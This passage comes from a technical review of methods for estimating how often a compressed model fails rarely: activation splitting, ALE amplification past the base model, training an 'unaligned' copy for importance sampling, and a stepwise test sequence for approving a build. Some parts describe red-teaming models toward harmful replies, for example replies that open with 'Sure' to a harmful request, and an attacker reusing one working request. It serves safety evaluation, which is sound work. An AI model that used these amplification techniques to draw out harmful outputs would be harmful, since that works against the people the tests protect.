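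Parulekar and Liu also apply multilevel splitting to the model's activations, using the target token's margin over the most likely other token as the score. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tended to overestimate their probabilities. The splitting estimates were centred closer to the true rates but more scattered. With α at 1.5, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with recombination on the two-layer model. With α at 2, recombination did better than splitting because its overestimates were penalised less.

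A developer deciding whether to release a build should probably use the higher α, but a single estimate could still be badly wrong. The methods' errors varied across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 4 to over 1,000. The true rates were also uncertain, since a rate of 1 in a billion is based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples.

Splitting avoids computing gradients through the whole model, but it needs many rounds of sampling and more computation than recombination. It also samples from a distribution fitted to activations on ordinary inputs. Compression changes the activations, so the developer would have to refit the distribution for each build. Even then, the distribution could assign the wrong probability to an emergency that produces unusual activations, and some sampled activations may not correspond to any real text.

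### Amplifying a failure that training made rare

A chat model can fail by chance on an ordinary prompt, because its output is partly random. ALE, a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, estimates how often it fails on a given prompt. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through their running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test instead.

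Fine-tuning made this failure rarer, so going in the opposite direction should make it more common. ALE computes new token probabilities from those of the base model and the fine-tuned one:

log p_α = log p_base + α · (log p_base − log p_tuned) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Positive values move past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one. If the base model chooses a failing token 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model chooses it 0.1% of the time, the resulting model chooses it about 9% of the time at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

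The method has three steps:

1. Generate replies at several values of α and measure how far they have moved from the base model's. This needs no labels.
2. Use these measurements to pick a value at which failures should be common but not yet close to 100%, then label 1,024 new replies there.
3. Count the failures, and use their token probabilities to calculate how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Follow that slope in a straight line back to the real models.

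In the main example, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented value), the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.121 · exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would give 1.4 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot when extrapolating this far.

The method still did well. Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. All but four estimates were within a factor of three, and the median error was a factor of about 1.4. For short pieces of code, each case needed 1,024 labelled replies and about 2,600 unlabelled ones, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of replies.

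Two of the larger errors, one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high, occurred when the model had to write whole functions, which can fail in several ways. For one function, importance sampling on the same replies gave an estimate 77 times too low, because none of the programs that made up its real failures appeared among the amplified ones.

For a compressed chat model, the developer could try extrapolating from the original model past the compressed build, to amplify whatever compression changed. Judging by Kaya's tests with doubled rounding errors, this would make harmful replies more common in some builds but rarer in others. The method also needs both models' probabilities for every token, so it can't be used with a student that divides text into tokens differently from its teacher.

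### Training a copy to fail

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train a copy of the tested model to fail more often. They then generate replies with the copy and use importance sampling to work out how often the tested model itself would fail. Training maximises

score for getting closer to the failure − λ · distance from the tested model

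The score must be something training can raise gradually, such as the probability of a word the failure requires. The distance term stops the copy from producing only one kind of failure. If the importance weights become too uneven, the method raises λ to keep the copy closer to the tested model.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, language models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. They chose mostly harmless events, such as a given word appearing in the reply, because they could measure the probabilities of these events accurately by other means. The rarest event had a probability of about 1 in a billion.

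The table covers events in which GPT-2 Small uses three words in a given order within 10 tokens. It shows how many replies each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten. The last column divides the computation for direct sampling by that for the new method, including training.

| Words | Probability | Replies, direct sampling | Replies, trained copy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
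| the, was, and | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
| the, was, people | 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4× |
| a, the, king | 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| the, was, village | 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

Training took 38,400 replies in the single-word tests, so the method saves computation only for rare events. For the most common event in the table, it used about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling. For single words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it reduced computation by a factor of around 1,000 or more. With only 128 replies after training, 95% of estimates for GPT-2's rarest words were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to show that compression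 doubled a failure rate.

The method can miss a kind of failure that its score does not favour. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a build answers a harmful request, and uses the probability of opening with "Sure" as the score. The trained copy will produce many replies that open this way. But if compression has made the build more likely to give a warning and then the instructions, the copy may almost never produce that kind of reply. The estimate would be too low, yet the importance weights would look normal because the missing replies never appear in the sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights cannot prove that the copy covers every kind of failure.

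### Finding one failure and estimating a rate

A search that finds one confirmed failure proves that the build can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it does. If a search finds 40 failing inputs for one build and 4 for another, the first build may not fail more often, because the 40 inputs may all be variations on one weakness.

Testers can also estimate a failure rate without finding a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Finding an input that gives a particular 256-bit string is practically impossible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate as 1 in 2^256.

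Which result matters more depends on where the inputs come from. For a car, the failure rate matters more because nobody chooses the traffic to make the policy fail. An attacker who finds one request that a chat model wrongly answers can send it again and share it with others, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests offers little protection.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a simplified model is safe, especially if the developer searched only the original model. Wu and Hilton note that failures found by one search method often help little against another. The same caution applies to a simplified model, because its weaknesses may differ from the original's. VIPER's tree for toy Pong missed the ball from a starting position that the original handled correctly, so no search of the original could have found that failure.

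### A test sequence for one build

A developer with one build to approve could proceed as follows:

1. **Compare the models on 2,000 ordinary inputs.** Include an 8-bit copy as a control if the build is quantized. With 10% churn, this can reliably detect a shift of about 2 percentage points. Even if the build has no failures, its failure rate could still be about 1 in 700.
2. **Run both models on at least 300 independent critical cases from each class.** A clean record puts the failure rate in that class below 1%, if the cases represent it. If the original succeeds where the build fails, simplification is the likely cause.
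3. **Search the build for failures.** Start some searches from disagreements and narrow margins, and others from random inputs so that the search is not confined to known weaknesses. A confirmed failure is a reason to repair or reject the build. If there is none, the developer has learned only that this search did not find one.
4. **Repair the build and repeat the earlier tests with fresh cases.** The repaired model is a new build, and fixing one behaviour may have damaged another.
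5. **Estimate the remaining failure rate.** If the highest tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000 or more, direct sampling is often affordable for a small model and makes the fewest assumptions. For lower rates, use two methods that could fail in different ways, such as splitting and importance sampling. First try both on a similar failure that is common enough to count directly. If they get that rate wrong, there is little reason to trust them on a rarer one. If they get it right, they could still miss a kind of failure that neither method samples.
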